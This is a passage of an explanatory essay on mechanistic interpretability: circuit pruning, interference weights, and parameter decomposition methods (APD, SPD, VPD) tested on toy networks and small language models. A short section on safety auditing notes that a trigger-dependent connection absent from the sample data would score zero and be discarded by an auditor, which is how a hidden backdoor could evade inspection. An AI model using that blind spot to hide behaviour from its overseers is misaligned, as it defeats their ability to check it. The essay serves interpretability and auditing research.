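The most worrying result came from prompts with two names, where the correct pronoun refers to the first. Drori pruned on examples in which the names always had different genders, so choosing the pronoun of the opposite gender to the second name also worked. The full model was right on 89% of different-gender prompts and 81% of same-gender prompts, so it can't have been relying on that shortcut. Of 100 pruning runs, 77 reached the target loss, but many of the resulting circuits failed on nearly every same-gender prompt and so would have misled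 anyone using them to predict the full model's behaviour there.

A commenter on the post offers an explanation that fits all of this. Deleting a node is itself an intervention, and a search that can delete any nodes may find deletions whose side effects happen to produce the right answer. The commenter proposes letting an adversary choose which of the supposedly irrelevant nodes to delete. A faithful circuit should keep working whichever nodes the adversary picks, provided restrictions stop the adversary from exploiting noise.

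Drori's evidence is about the pruning, so it remains unclear whether training with sparse weights is worthwhile. He also set deleted nodes to zero, whereas Gao and colleagues set them to their averages. In hindsight, he thinks averages might have given more faithful circuits, though matching a pronoun would then take around 100 nodes. The evidence for the bracket circuit is stronger than for most, because it led to a correct prediction of a failure in the unpruned model. A correct prediction of this kind is less likely to happen by chance than a low loss on the task used for pruning.

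### Whether safety work can ignore interference

If interference weights are only noise, an auditor might be able to filter them out and study the rest. Olah and colleagues lean towards this view for alignment, the problem of whether a model pursues the goals its developers intended. A model gains nothing from an interference weight, so one wouldn't expect organised, purposeful behaviour to depend on it. Results from the tiny language model support this a little, since its most effective weights were overwhelmingly helpful. But they aren't fully convinced, and say the claim "warrants serious scrutiny". They think the answer may decide whether we can analyse a model globally at all.

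They also mention a hypothesis that interference weights are one cause of adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a network fail. The weight from "IN" to "utions", for example, does little damage on ordinary text because other paths outweigh it, but an attacker can search for unusual inputs where they don't. In one of the toy experiments, features came in two groups that never occurred together. The connections between the groups varied more in strength than those within them, and some were very large and negative. Ordinary data never uses such connections, so training doesn't push them to shrink. Anyone concerned with deliberate attacks therefore needs to include them in the analysis.

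Effectiveness and helpfulness also pose a difficulty for alignment because they are averages over a sample of text (537 million tokens for effectiveness). A connection that matters only after a trigger absent from that sample scores exactly zero, the same as a dead interference weight, so an auditor who discards ineffective weights would discard it too.

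## What counts as one mechanism when computations share weights

Turner and colleagues expected that better units would simplify their tiny model more than a better filter for its connections. The number of mechanisms we count in a model also depends on the unit we use. Researchers have tried neurons, attention heads, features, circuits and parameter components, but shared weights cause problems for all five.

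### Neurons

Each neuron in the worked example takes part in about 1,250 ANDs, so a neuron is not a mechanism in that example. Many researchers assume the same is true of language models, which is one reason they train dictionaries. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested that assumption on Llama 3.1 8B, an open model with about 459,000 neurons.

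The model had to choose a verb that agrees with its subject, such as "have" after "The secretaries near the cars". The researchers estimated how much each neuron contributed to the gap between the scores of the right and wrong verbs. They took the neurons with the highest estimates as the circuit and fixed all the others at their average activations. The circuit was sufficient if the gap survived. They also fixed only the circuit's neurons to see whether the gap disappeared. A circuit of about 200 neurons passed both tests almost perfectly, and circuits of sparse autoencoder features were no smaller.

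Earlier comparisons favoured dictionaries partly because they used the output of the feed-forward layer, where a weight matrix has already mixed the neurons together. Circuits built from those outputs were about 100 times larger than circuits built from the neurons' own activations. More accurate estimates of each neuron's contribution closed the rest of the gap.

These results weaken the claim that finding a small circuit for a chosen task requires a dictionary. Using neurons as the units also avoids reconstruction error. But finding a small circuit doesn't show that its neurons serve only that task. In the worked example, the AND of features 1 and 2 relies on about 25 of the 10,000 neurons. Holding all the other neurons constant preserves the AND, and holding only those 25 constant destroys it. The layer would pass both tests even though each of the 25 neurons also serves other computations.

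Arora and colleagues' second case is a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas. Their method returned 257 neurons. They picked 23 of these by hand and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Scaling a group's activations changed the model's top answer as expected for every group except "state". Across 50 such questions, adjusting a single "say a capital" neuron switched most answers from the capital to the state.

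The groups have clearer meanings than the individual neurons in them. According to automatically generated descriptions, one neuron in the "Dallas" group responds mainly to Houston, and one in the "say Austin" group responds mainly to words ending in "un". Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily. The connections are an even bigger problem, because recovering just over 80% of the verb-agreement behaviour took about 100,000 of them.

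### Attention heads

Each attention head has its own weights, and researchers usually study heads one at a time. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) split the weights of a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters into pieces, using a method that ignores the boundaries between heads. In the attention layer they studied most closely, none of the pieces that determine where the model attends lay entirely within one head.

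Attention to the previous token is the clearest case. Several heads in one layer do this, though only the strongest would usually be called the previous-token head. Two pieces of the weights, needed on 96.7% and 99.8% of tokens, produce the behaviour in these heads, and removing the interaction between the two pieces eliminates attention to recent tokens in all of them.

This means that an explanation of one head can leave out much of the mechanism. It doesn't establish superposition, because a layer can spread its jobs over several heads without having more jobs than heads.

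### Features and circuits

A feature is a result of computation, so a list of features leaves out what produced them. Two mechanisms can write the same feature, and one mechanism can write several. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) makes a similar point about methods based on activations, which show what was active on an input and what it did but give no canonical way to divide the model into reusable parts. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) proposes defining mechanisms first and then describing features in terms of them.

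Circuits are closer to what we want, since they include the connections. But someone has to name the task before searching for its circuit, and an auditor doesn't have a list of the tasks. Circuits also overlap. In the worked example, every AND would have its own circuit, and deleting one circuit's neurons would damage many of the others.

### A mechanism as a vector of weights

A network's weights and biases can be written as one long list $\theta$ of $N$ numbers, which is a point in an $N$-dimensional space. In Bushnaq and Mendel's construction, this list is a sum

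$$\theta = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \theta_t$$

with one vector for each small network. They suggested that trained networks might have the same structure, in which case one could try to recover the $\theta_t$.

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues look for vectors $\theta_c$, called parameter components, with four properties:

1. They add up to the trained weights.
2. Few of them are necessary on any one input.
3. On an input $x$ that needs the set $S(x)$, every larger set gives nearly the same output. That is, $f(x \mid \sum_{c \in S}\theta_c) \approx f(x \mid \theta)$ for every $S$ that contains $S(x)$.
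4. Each is as simple as possible.

Without the fourth property, simplicity, the whole network could count as a single component. The usual measure of simplicity is rank. A rank-one matrix has the form $uv^\top$. Multiplying an input by this matrix gives $u$ scaled by the input's dot product with $v$, which *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) describes as reading one direction and writing another. A rank-two matrix is the sum of two such matrices.

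### Why mechanisms can't outnumber parameters

Weight space, like activation space, has room for exponentially many nearly perpendicular directions, so it may seem that mechanisms could outnumber parameters, just as features outnumber dimensions.

Mechanisms can't be read off a network's weights the way features can be read off its activations, because the weights aren't sparse in the same way. An activation vector contains only the few features that are on, so reading one of them picks up little noise from the rest. The weight vector always contains every mechanism, including those the current input doesn't need. If the weight vector were a sum of $T$ random vectors $\theta_t$ of equal length, one per mechanism, in a space of $N$ parameters, then the noise in detecting any one of them would be about $\sqrt{T/N}$ times the signal, which exceeds the signal once $T$ is larger than $N$.

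Linear algebra gives a sharper version. If $T > N$, there are numbers $c_t$, not all zero, with $\sum_t c_t\theta_t = 0$. Therefore

$$\sum_t (1 + \delta c_t)\,\theta_t = \theta$$

for any $\delta$. Scaling some of the mechanisms up or down in this pattern changes nothing in the network, so they can't be independent parts of it.

A layer can compute more ANDs than it has input weights, but those ANDs are not independent. Suppose we widen the worked example to 100,000 input features and keep the 10,000 neurons and the connection probability of 0.05. The layer then has a billion input weights and five billion pairs of features. About 25 neurons still connect to both features in each pair, and the average errors are unchanged, so the layer computes an AND for every pair. But these ANDs can't be chosen one by one, because changing a single connection affects about 5,000 of them. Using all five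 billion would also require more weights to read them out.

### Do the parts add up to the weights?

The requirement that components add up to the trained weights is an assumption about how networks share weights. Olah and colleagues made this assumption until a very small example led them to doubt it.

Two features, $x_1$ and $x_2$, are never on together and share one dimension in opposite directions, so the network stores $h = x_1 - x_2$. The network has to double each feature, and a single weight of 2 does this for both, since $\mathrm{ReLU}(2h)$ is $2x_1$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(-2h)$ is $2x_2$. Suppose we split the weight into $w_1 + w_2$, one part for each feature. When only $x_1$ is on, $w_1$ alone has to double it, so $w_1 = 2$. By the same argument, $w_2 = 2$. The parts add up to 4, but the network's weight is 2, which is their maximum.

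This also happens when features aren't opposite. If three features lie at 120 degrees to one another in two dimensions and the network multiplies everything by 5, then using one rank-one piece per feature, $5\,v_iv_i^\top$, gives a total that multiplies by 7.5. For $n$ directions spread evenly over $d$ dimensions, the total is too large by a factor of $n/d$. Shrinking the pieces until they add up correctly doesn't help, because each feature's own piece then multiplies it by only 3.33, and the remaining 1.67 has to come from the other two pieces.

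The same thing happens in the worked example. On its own, the AND of two features needs neurons with a weight of 1 from each feature and a bias of $-1$. A neuron with 50 inputs serves 1,225 such ANDs. If we add up their separate requirements, each weight is 49 and the bias is $-1{,}225$. The real values are 1 and $-1$, again the largest single requirement in size, so the ANDs aren't additive parts of these weights. Other ways of splitting the input weights do add up:

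| Split of the input weights | Pieces | Do they add up? | Pieces needed with eleven features on |
|---|---|---|---|
| One per AND | 499,500 | No | 55 |
| One per neuron | 10,000 | Yes | about 1,000 |
| One per input feature | 1,000 | Yes | 11 |

The split by input feature has the properties that Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues ask for, if we treat the biases as one extra component that every input needs. This split has 1,000 pieces for half a million ANDs. The weights that read out the ANDs split into one piece per AND. So under this definition, the AND of features 1 and 2 isn't a single component. It uses two input pieces, each shared with 998 other ANDs, and its own readout piece.

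One response is to define the units by the weights. On this view the doubling network has one mechanism, which doubles whatever is on the line. That seems right to me, if only because no change to the weight could stop the network from doubling $x_1$ without also affecting $x_2$. Giving every feature that passes through a small matrix a separate component would also take far more numbers to describe. Olah and colleagues find this response less natural when features share weights only partly, with different values for each, as in their network with 128 features in 16 dimensions.

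We could avoid some of the difficulty by requiring only that, for every subset of the mechanisms, some setting of the weights carries out just that subset. These settings need not be sums of fixed parts. The worked example roughly meets this requirement. Cutting feature 1's connections to the 25 neurons it shares with feature 2 removes their AND, while each other AND involving feature 1 loses on average 1.25 of its 25 neurons. So we can remove one AND by editing the weights, even though no additive part corresponds to it.

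The early successes of parameter decomposition provide little evidence about additivity in networks with shared neurons. One used a toy network that compresses 40 features into 10 dimensions. The features share dimensions, but each row of the weight matrix serves one feature, so the rows are already the additive parts. Similarly, every neuron in a hand-built test network belonged to one component. When a ReLU neuron serves several mechanisms, its response to one depends on the others, because their inputs move it closer to or further from its threshold. Bushnaq and Mendel's construction shows that weights can be additive even then, but nobody has trained a network known to work that way.

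Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues have since moved from toy networks to a language model, whose computations probably share neurons. Keeping only the pieces needed on each token raised the model's loss from 2.71 to about 2.94. This suggests that additivity holds at least approximately, though it's unclear how much of the rise comes from failures of additivity and how much from imperfect training of the decomposition.

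Some alternatives don't require the components to add up to the network's weights. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* describes Local Loss Landscape Decomposition, which also looks for directions in the space of weights. It fits them to the gradients, the directions in which individual examples would push the weights, rather than to the weights themselves.

### How finely to split

At the extremes, a decomposition could treat the whole network as one mechanism or give every input its own. To do the latter, one could make up a component $\theta_x$ for each training example $x$ that reproduces the network's output on $x$, then add a filler component so that the total matches the trained weights. Only one component would be necessary per input. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues point out that this is a lookup table, and that their third property rules it out because the components made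 up for other inputs would not be harmless when left in.

The same test rules out subtler kinds of over-splitting. Suppose a network represents the days of the week as seven evenly spaced points $v_i$ on the unit circle, and a mechanism moves to the next day by applying a rotation $R$ of one seventh of a turn. We could split the mechanism into seven pieces $R\,v_iv_i^\top$, one for each day. Using only today's piece gives the right answer, but using all seven gives a result $3.5$ times too long. Adding a filler of $-2.5R$ would correct the total, but the error would return whenever we removed the filler and kept the pieces.

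The better description is a single mechanism of rank two. One can write it as two rank-one pieces that are used together, but any two perpendicular reading directions in the plane would work equally well, so neither piece means anything by itself. Sharkey, who helped develop parameter decomposition, said in Filan's interview *Lee Sharkey on Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition* that multi-dimensional features like this one were among the reasons for developing the method.

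The language model results provide some evidence that the number of pieces doesn't depend only on how many are allowed. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues varied the number of available pieces by a factor of eight, and the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000. By contrast, transcoders with about 4,000 and 32,000 features used nearly all of them, because the larger dictionaries split broad features into narrower ones. The stable count is encouraging, but the units could still be wrong, since all the runs used the same approach to simplicity.

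Splitting can also stop too early. In one hand-built network, 64 circuits share layers only 21 neurons wide, and just one circuit is active at a time. Eight circuits may write to the same target neurons. If circuit $i$ has the matrix $u v_i^\top$, then

$$\sum_{i=1}^{8} u v_i^\top = u\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{8} v_i\Big)^{\!\top},$$

which still has rank one. A method that only limits rank has no reason to separate them. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues therefore added a penalty on pieces that are used often. They had seen signs of the problem in practice, where some pieces did two unrelated jobs depending on whether their reading was positive or negative. In the doubling network, no penalty could separate the two jobs, since an additive split doesn't exist.

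Another problem arises when two parts always run together. Filan asked Sharkey about a car's steering wheel and speedometer. Both are in use whenever the car is moving, so describing them as one component reduces the number of components by one without changing the total complexity. Sharkey answered that whether to separate them depends on which function of the car we want to explain. If we only care about getting from A to B, we can remove the speedometer and nothing changes. The brakes are separable from the engine because the car often doesn't need the brakes. Filan concluded that the inputs have to be diverse enough to show which parts can operate separately.

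The weights can make two such parts look like one. Let $W_1$ and $W_2$ be the outgoing weights of two input features. Then

$$W_1e_1^\top + W_2e_2^\top = \tfrac12(W_1+W_2)(e_1+e_2)^\top + \tfrac12(W_1-W_2)(e_1-e_2)^\top,$$

where $e_1$ and $e_2$ pick out the two features. If the features always have equal values in the data, the last term reads zero every time. A decomposition could then report one mechanism and an unused remainder, and the remainder would start to matter on the first input that contained only one of the features. Replying to a comment on *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, one of the researchers agreed that the method would have trouble separating circuits that are perfectly correlated in when they are used, or many circuits in one layer that are all used on every token.

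The set of mechanisms depends on the data as well as on the network. Vigouroux and Sharkey (2026) use this dependence deliberately in *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*. They look only for the components that process chosen inputs, and let one large catch-all component handle everything else.

A component can in principle span the whole network, but storing even one such component takes as much memory as the model itself, so Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues split each matrix separately into rank-one pieces and then group pieces that tend to be needed together. The grouping compares only pieces needed at the same token, so it can miss a mechanism whose parts work at different tokens, such as one that finds an earlier occurrence of the current word and copies what came next. The researchers also didn't tune the setting that balances the number of groups against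 their complexity, and they rarely used the groups in their analyses because the pieces were already fairly easy to interpret. The roughly 10,000 units they report in their main decomposition are therefore pieces of single matrices, and the number of complete mechanisms is unknown.

It isn't clear that a network has a true number of mechanisms. Sharkey told Filan that he hadn't made up his mind. He suggested that even the designer of a toy network may prefer their own account of it only because other correct accounts need more parts or more complicated ones. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues call components with all four properties strong candidates for a network's true mechanisms, but add in a footnote that this assumes such mechanisms exist in networks that aren't toys. They also say they lack a principled measure of how simple a component's computation is, and that rank is only a stand-in.

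There is also no sharp line between the components an input needs and those it doesn't. The language model needed an average of 205 components per token, counting every component with an estimated importance above zero. Using only those above 0.5 raised the loss from 2.94 to 3.02. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues suggest that a future method might instead offer a range of descriptions for each input, from a few components that roughly match the model's output to many that match it closely.

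## Splitting the weights so that few parts are active on each input

The four properties of a parameter component describe a good split of the weights but not how to find one. Three methods search for such a split by training candidate components. Each method keeps the weights of a trained network fixed and adjusts the components until they add up to those weights and the network needs only a few of them on any one input.

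### Few active mechanisms instead of few active features

Training a dictionary rewards few active features, while training a decomposition rewards few active mechanisms. The two often give the same answer. In the toy network that stores five features in two dimensions, each feature has its own column of the weight matrix, so one active feature means one active column.

A transcoder and a decomposition of the weights should give different answers when one mechanism handles many features. Suppose a layer multiplies a residual stream 768 numbers wide by a fixed matrix, and the stream carries 30,000 features, 60 of them on at a time. A transcoder can reproduce this layer with one entry per feature, which reads the feature's direction and writes the direction the matrix maps it to. These entries hold about 46 million numbers, although the matrix has only 590,000. Training would also favor an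 even larger dictionary, in which narrower features allow fewer entries to be active. But the network applies the whole matrix whichever features are on, with no separate machinery for each, so a decomposition of the weights should return a single component of rank 768 that is active on every input. Splitting the matrix into one piece per feature fails because the pieces for overlapping features add up to a different matrix.

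*Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025), which introduced the first of the three methods, uses an example of this kind. It suggests defining a feature as a property of the input that activates a particular mechanism. By this definition, "cat or car" is a feature only if the network has a mechanism dedicated to both together.

Their preference for few mechanisms comes from the minimum description length principle, under which the best account of the data is the shortest complete one. The single component is shorter than the transcoder only as a description of the layer on all inputs, because on a single input the transcoder's 60 active entries hold about 92,000 numbers, far fewer than the matrix.

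Counting active mechanisms is useful only if some of a network's mechanisms are inactive on each input. Bushnaq and colleagues assume this, because otherwise the network would have no separable parts to find. Some mechanisms can still be active on every input, but the criterion gives no reason to split them further.

### Attribution-based parameter decomposition

The first method, from January 2025, is attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD). Each of its components $P_c$ is a full set of weights, as large as the network itself. Training lowers three losses:

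1. The faithfulness loss is the mean squared difference between the sum of all the components and the network's weights.
2. For the minimality loss, APD estimates how much each component contributes to the output on the current input. It adds up the $k$ components with the highest estimates, runs the network with that sum as its weights, and measures how far the output moves from the original.
3. The simplicity loss penalises the active components for using many directions or many layers. It equals
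$$\sum_c s_c(x)\sum_{l,m}|\lambda_{c,l,m}|^p,$$
where $s_c(x)$ is 1 for an active component and 0 otherwise, $\lambda_{c,l,m}$ is the $m$th singular value of component $c$'s matrix in layer $l$, and $p$ is between 0 and 1.

A matrix's rank is the number of its nonzero singular values, so the last penalty roughly counts ranks. With $p = 0.5$, the penalty is 2 for a matrix with two singular values of 1, but only 1.19 for a matrix with the same Frobenius norm and a single nonzero singular value of 1.41.

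The contribution estimates come from gradients, which measure how fast the output changes as each weight changes, because testing every combination of removals directly would take too many runs.

Braun and colleagues tested APD on three small networks whose mechanisms they believed they knew. The first was the toy network of Elhage and colleagues, with either five features in two dimensions or 40 in ten. APD found one component per feature in both cases, and the recovered columns pointed in almost exactly the right directions, with average cosine similarities of 0.998 and 0.996. Singular value decomposition, the standard way to split a matrix into rank-one pieces, can't find one component per feature here because the number of pieces it returns is at most the matrix's rank, which here is two or ten.

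But the columns were about 11% and 6.5% too short. Braun and colleagues suspect that the simplicity loss conflicts with the minimality loss. This is plausible because shrinking a singular value, like removing it, lowers the simplicity penalty.

The second network was meant to test the case where functions share neurons. It receives 100 inputs between $-1$ and 1, few of them nonzero, and has to output $x_i + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_i)$ for each. A fixed random matrix gives each input its own direction in a 1,000-dimensional residual stream. The stream carries $x_i$ to the output by itself, which leaves 50 neurons to compute 100 ReLU functions. The trained network had a lower loss than one that computes 50 of the functions perfectly and ignores the rest. Braun and colleagues called this "compressed computation" because they suspected it might depend less on sparse inputs than computation in superposition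 does.

They gave APD 130 components because some always fall out of use during training, and it found one for each of the 100 functions. They then ran the network with half of the components removed. The output changed little unless the removed half included the components for the active inputs, in which case it changed a lot. But some components also carried part of a second function, so removing them made the output worse on inputs that needed that second function.

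The third network had the same task but split the 50 neurons between two layers. APD again found components for the individual functions, each using neurons in both layers, but more of the components mixed two functions.

### What the 50-neuron network really computes

*Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* argues that the second network was a poor test, because its success depends on an accident of its design. The 100 random directions in the residual stream overlap slightly, so the stream returns each input with a little of the others mixed in. If $W_E$ is the matrix that writes the inputs into the stream, the stream returns $W_E^\top W_E x$ instead of $x$. The neurons have to make up the difference as well as compute the ReLUs, so in effect their target is

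$$\mathrm{ReLU}(x) + Mx, \qquad M = I - W_E^\top W_E.$$

The diagonal of $M$ is zero, and its 9,900 other entries are typically about 0.03 in size. Each is small compared with a ReLU function, but together they can matter.

The researchers rebuilt the network as a single layer of 50 neurons so that they could set $M$ themselves. A network that computes half of the functions and ignores the others has an average loss of 0.0833 per function. With $M = 0$ and sparse inputs, the trained network did no better. It did better with a random $M$ in place of the original one, and its advantage grew with the size of the entries of $M$, up to a size of about 0.03. When they continued training a network without the $M$ it had been trained with, its loss immediately returned to that of computing only half of the functions.

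The trained weights also match this explanation. Most of what the neurons read and write lies in the 50 directions in which $M$ has its largest eigenvalues. When one input is on, the network produces only about 70% of the correct ReLU output. Weights built by factorising $M$ alone beat the simple solution over a range of sizes of $M$, but they did worse than the trained network. The explanation is therefore incomplete, which is why the title includes "probably".

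This removes the main evidence that APD can separate functions when a trained network actually computes more of them than it has neurons. The two-layer version uses the same task and the same kind of random directions, so its results are doubtful for the same reason, although the analysis covered only one layer.

The results on stored features still hold, since that network has no such mixing term. APD also still found parts of the weights that matter for particular inputs. But Braun and colleagues judged these parts by comparing them with the mechanisms they expected to find, so the match is weaker evidence if the network worked differently. A better test would be to decompose a network that still shares neurons when trained on clean labels. The network that Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim trained with a different loss may be a candidate.

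### Rank-one pieces and random ablation

APD has to store full-size components, which takes a lot of memory. It also requires the researcher to choose $k$, the number of active components, which nobody knows in advance for a real model, and it gave the right answer only in a narrow range of settings. Gradients can also be poor estimates of the effect of removing a component. For example, a saturated attention pattern barely responds to small changes, so everything that contributes to it looks unimportant.

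*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, from June 2025, replaced each of these parts. The method it introduced, SPD, splits each weight matrix $W$ separately into rank-one pieces:

$$W \approx \sum_c U_c V_c^\top.$$

The number of pieces may exceed the rank of $W$. A piece of a 768-by-3,072 matrix takes 3,840 numbers to store, about 600 times fewer than the full matrix takes.

Instead of estimating contributions from gradients, SPD trains a small network for each piece. This network sees how strongly the current activations match the piece's reading direction $V_c$ and outputs a causal importance $g_c$ between 0 and 1, a prediction of how far the piece can safely be scaled down. Training tests the prediction by multiplying every piece by

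$$m_c = g_c + (1-g_c)\,r_c,$$

where $r_c$ is a fresh random number between 0 and 1. A piece with importance 1 always stays whole, a piece with importance 0 can end up anywhere between absent and whole, and a piece with importance 0.95 can lose at most 5%. One loss measures how far these random changes move the network's output. Another does the same while changing only one layer at a time. A third penalises the sum of the importances, each raised to a power $p$, since otherwise SPD could satisfy the other losses by calling every piece important.

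Removing random amounts of the unimportant pieces is a stricter test than removing all of them at once. Suppose two pieces push the output equally far in opposite directions. Removing both leaves the output unchanged, but removing only one changes it, so SPD has to count both as important.

The importance penalty is also harder to reduce by splitting than a penalty on the strengths of dictionary entries. A dictionary can replace one entry at full strength with two at half strength, which lowers the total penalty if the strengths are squared. When SPD splits a needed piece in two, the network still needs both halves, so each gets an importance near 1 and the penalty for that piece roughly doubles.

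SPD recovered the columns of the toy network almost exactly, with cosine similarities of 1.000 and lengths within about 1% of the originals. Shrinkage disappeared because the penalty acts on the importances rather than the size of the weights.

SPD also distinguished mechanisms from features in a direct test. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey inserted an identity matrix, which changes nothing, between the compressing and expanding steps of the toy network. With five features and two dimensions, SPD found five pieces in the compressing matrix and two in the identity matrix. With 40 features and ten dimensions, it found 40 and ten. A transcoder could have kept splitting the identity into narrower features. APD failed on this network.

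SPD and APD also gave different results for the 50-neuron network. Both methods split the matrix feeding the neurons into one piece for each of the 100 inputs. But APD split the neurons' output matrix into 100 components, while SPD split it into 50 pieces that were active together on every input, forming a single mechanism of rank 50. The researchers attribute APD's answer to a badly chosen $k$. They had been unsure which answer to expect, so the correct decomposition wasn't entirely known even for a network built for testing.

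SPD's decomposition depended on the size of the importance penalty. When the penalty was too small, several pieces became important for the same input. When it was too large, the rank-50 mechanism broke into roughly 100 pieces, as in APD, and the importances fell well below 1. The reconstruction losses also rose, which gives a researcher some warning that the penalty is too large. But in a language model these losses never reach zero, so it is harder to tell which penalty is right.

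SPD also handled a version with 102 functions and 51 neurons spread over three layers, whereas APD had difficulty with more than two layers. Results on the deeper networks varied with the random starting point.

### Small transformers and two facts in GPT-2

*Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*, from November 2025, applied SPD to transformers. SPD calculates importance separately at each token. In "Sat by the river bank, the bank manager", the second "bank" probably matters more for what follows "manager", but a method that uses only each token's own activation can't distinguish them. Christensen and Smith therefore added a small attention network so that the importances could depend on the other tokens.

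Their first model had two attention layers with one head each. Its input was a random sequence that contained a special marker token and ended with the same marker, and it had to output whatever token had followed the first marker. To do this, the model has to record, at the token after the first marker, what came before it. Then, at the final marker, it has to find that token and copy it. SPD found one piece in each of the three matrices that determine the recording step, and one in each of the two that determine where the final marker attends. It found eleven in the matrix that supplies the content to copy, with about five active at once. Using several pieces there makes sense, because one dimension would hardly be enough to distinguish 128 possible tokens.

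The decomposed model reproduced the original's output almost perfectly, but its attention pattern in the first layer differed noticeably from the original's. The KL divergence (a measure of the difference between two probability distributions) between the two models' attention patterns was 0.385 in the first layer and 0.002 in the second. Testing only the final output would not have revealed the first-layer difference.

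They then decomposed GPT-2 Small using two sentences, one about Kobe Bryant playing basketball and one about Tiger Woods playing golf. With so little data, most pieces are free to take on computations that the original model never performed. To discourage this, they replaced only a random subset of the layers at a time, so that the pieces had to work alongside the model's own weights.

In total, 96 pieces were active. Two pieces in the first feed-forward layer were active only on the name of the basketball player, and one only on "Woods". Removing the directions of one athlete's pieces from the original weights made the model much less likely to name the right sport for that athlete and hardly affected the other sentence. A check on 100 invented examples gave some evidence that the effect extended beyond the two sentences.

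This is evidence that the pieces affect those answers, but weaker evidence that they are where the model stores the facts. Christensen and Smith cite earlier work showing that one can edit a fact in a place where the network doesn't store it. Two sentences are also too few to show what else a piece does, so a piece that looks like "Woods plays golf" might be part of a more general mechanism that other inputs would expose. The count of 96 also needs a caveat, because a head stays on and attends equally to every token when no piece determines where it attends.

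### Adversarial ablation

Random ablation was too weak a test for larger models. After training an SPD-style decomposition of a language model, Bushnaq and colleagues found that they could choose which unimportant pieces to remove so that the model's predictions were worse than random guessing. Random sampling rarely produces such combinations.

For example, suppose each of 10,000 unimportant pieces raises or lowers an output by a random amount, typically about 0.001. Scaling all of them by random amounts typically changes the output by about 0.06, because most of the changes cancel. Removing only the pieces that lower the output raises it by about 4, roughly 70 times as much.

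Their method, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), published in 2026 with the company Goodfire, adds an adversary that repeatedly adjusts the amounts $r_c$ to make the error as large as possible. Training then changes the pieces and importances to reduce that error. VPD also keeps the random ablation loss, mainly because it makes training less likely to stall early on.

VPD also differs from SPD by adding a remainder to the pieces of each matrix, so that together they always sum exactly to the matrix. The remainder always has importance 0, and a separate loss keeps it small. VPD replaces SPD's small network for each piece with one large network that predicts the importances of all the pieces together from activations throughout the model.

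VPD also adds the penalty on pieces that are used often. For $n$ tokens in a batch, the combined penalty on importance and frequency is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_c s_c\left[1 + \tfrac12\log_2(1+s_c)\right],$$

where $s_c$ adds up the importances of piece $c$ over the batch, each raised to the power $p$. It is roughly the number of tokens that need the piece. With the 32,768 tokens that the researchers used per batch, a piece needed on half of them costs 4.0. If it combines two unrelated jobs, each needed on a quarter of the tokens, splitting it costs 3.75. Without the logarithm, both versions would cost the same. The saving is small, but it is enough to favour the split where the two parts are separable.

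### When the adversary is too strong

Requiring the network to withstand every ablation would rule out correct decompositions of networks that compute in superposition. The 10,000 pieces in the calculation above could be idle mechanisms that share weights, whose combined noise stays small only because its signs are random. An adversary free to choose any ablation would remove the pieces whose noise has one sign and keep the rest, ruining the output even if every piece were correct.

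Bushnaq and colleagues reduce this problem in evaluation by making the adversary choose one set of amounts for a whole batch of texts. The noise from idle mechanisms differs from text to text, so a choice that exploits it on one text shouldn't do much on the others, but a real flaw in the decomposition should show up on many texts. During training they use a version that takes less compute, in which the adversary keeps its choices from one batch to the next and improves them in three small steps each time.

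The result still depends on how hard the adversary tries. On their language model, they measured how far the output moved, in nats of KL divergence per token:

| Adversary's steps | KL divergence from the original |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

If the ablated model gave every token in its vocabulary the same probability, the divergence would be at most 10.8. So an adversary with 160 steps makes the model confidently wrong, even though it changes only pieces the method marked as unimportant.

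The researchers expect much better robustness to be possible, but they don't say how much would be enough. They suggest judging a decomposition by the ablations that someone might want to perform, and accepting rare failures elsewhere. That seems reasonable for someone who edits a model or studies how it handles ordinary text, but it is less reassuring for someone who wants to combine explanations of many inputs into an account of the whole model. Each explanation depends on the pieces it leaves out doing no harm in any combination.

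VPD groups pieces only after training, which also makes its test stricter. If two pieces belong to one mechanism, the adversary should have to scale them together, but during training it can scale them separately. VPD may therefore penalise a split for damage that removing the whole mechanism wouldn't cause.

### A language model with 67 million parameters

The largest experiment used the four-layer language model, which Bushnaq and colleagues had trained on part of a large public collection of text and code. VPD split all 24 weight matrices in the model's attention and feed-forward layers, about 28 million weights in total, but not the matrices that turn tokens into activations and activations into predictions.

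They allowed 38,912 pieces, of which 9,972 were in use at the end. An average of 205 were active per token, about 2% of those in use. The second layer had 19 active per token, the third had 50, and the fourth had 92.

By my arithmetic, 205 pieces hold at most about 790,000 numbers, just under 3% of the decomposed weights. Estimates of how many mechanisms a large model could contain depend on the share of weights used on each token, and the figure of a million mechanisms in a trillion-parameter model was based on a share of one millionth. A larger model may well use a smaller share than 3%, but few other measurements bear on the question.

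The pieces in use are also fewer than an exact split of the matrices would normally need. Each of the 24 matrices can have a rank of up to 768, for a total of 18,432. In the attention layer that the researchers studied most closely, the four matrices had 15, 48, 226 and 97 pieces in use. These counts don't suggest that the weights contain more mechanisms than dimensions. Either this model rarely computes in superposition, or VPD merges separate mechanisms.

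Bushnaq and colleagues then ran the model with different parts of the decomposition in place:

| Pieces in place | Loss | Share of the original training that reaches the same loss |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All pieces, without the remainder | 2.72 | 82% |
| All pieces, each scaled by a random amount between its importance and 1 | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only pieces with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
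| Each piece scaled by its importance | 2.99 | 9% |
| Only pieces with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

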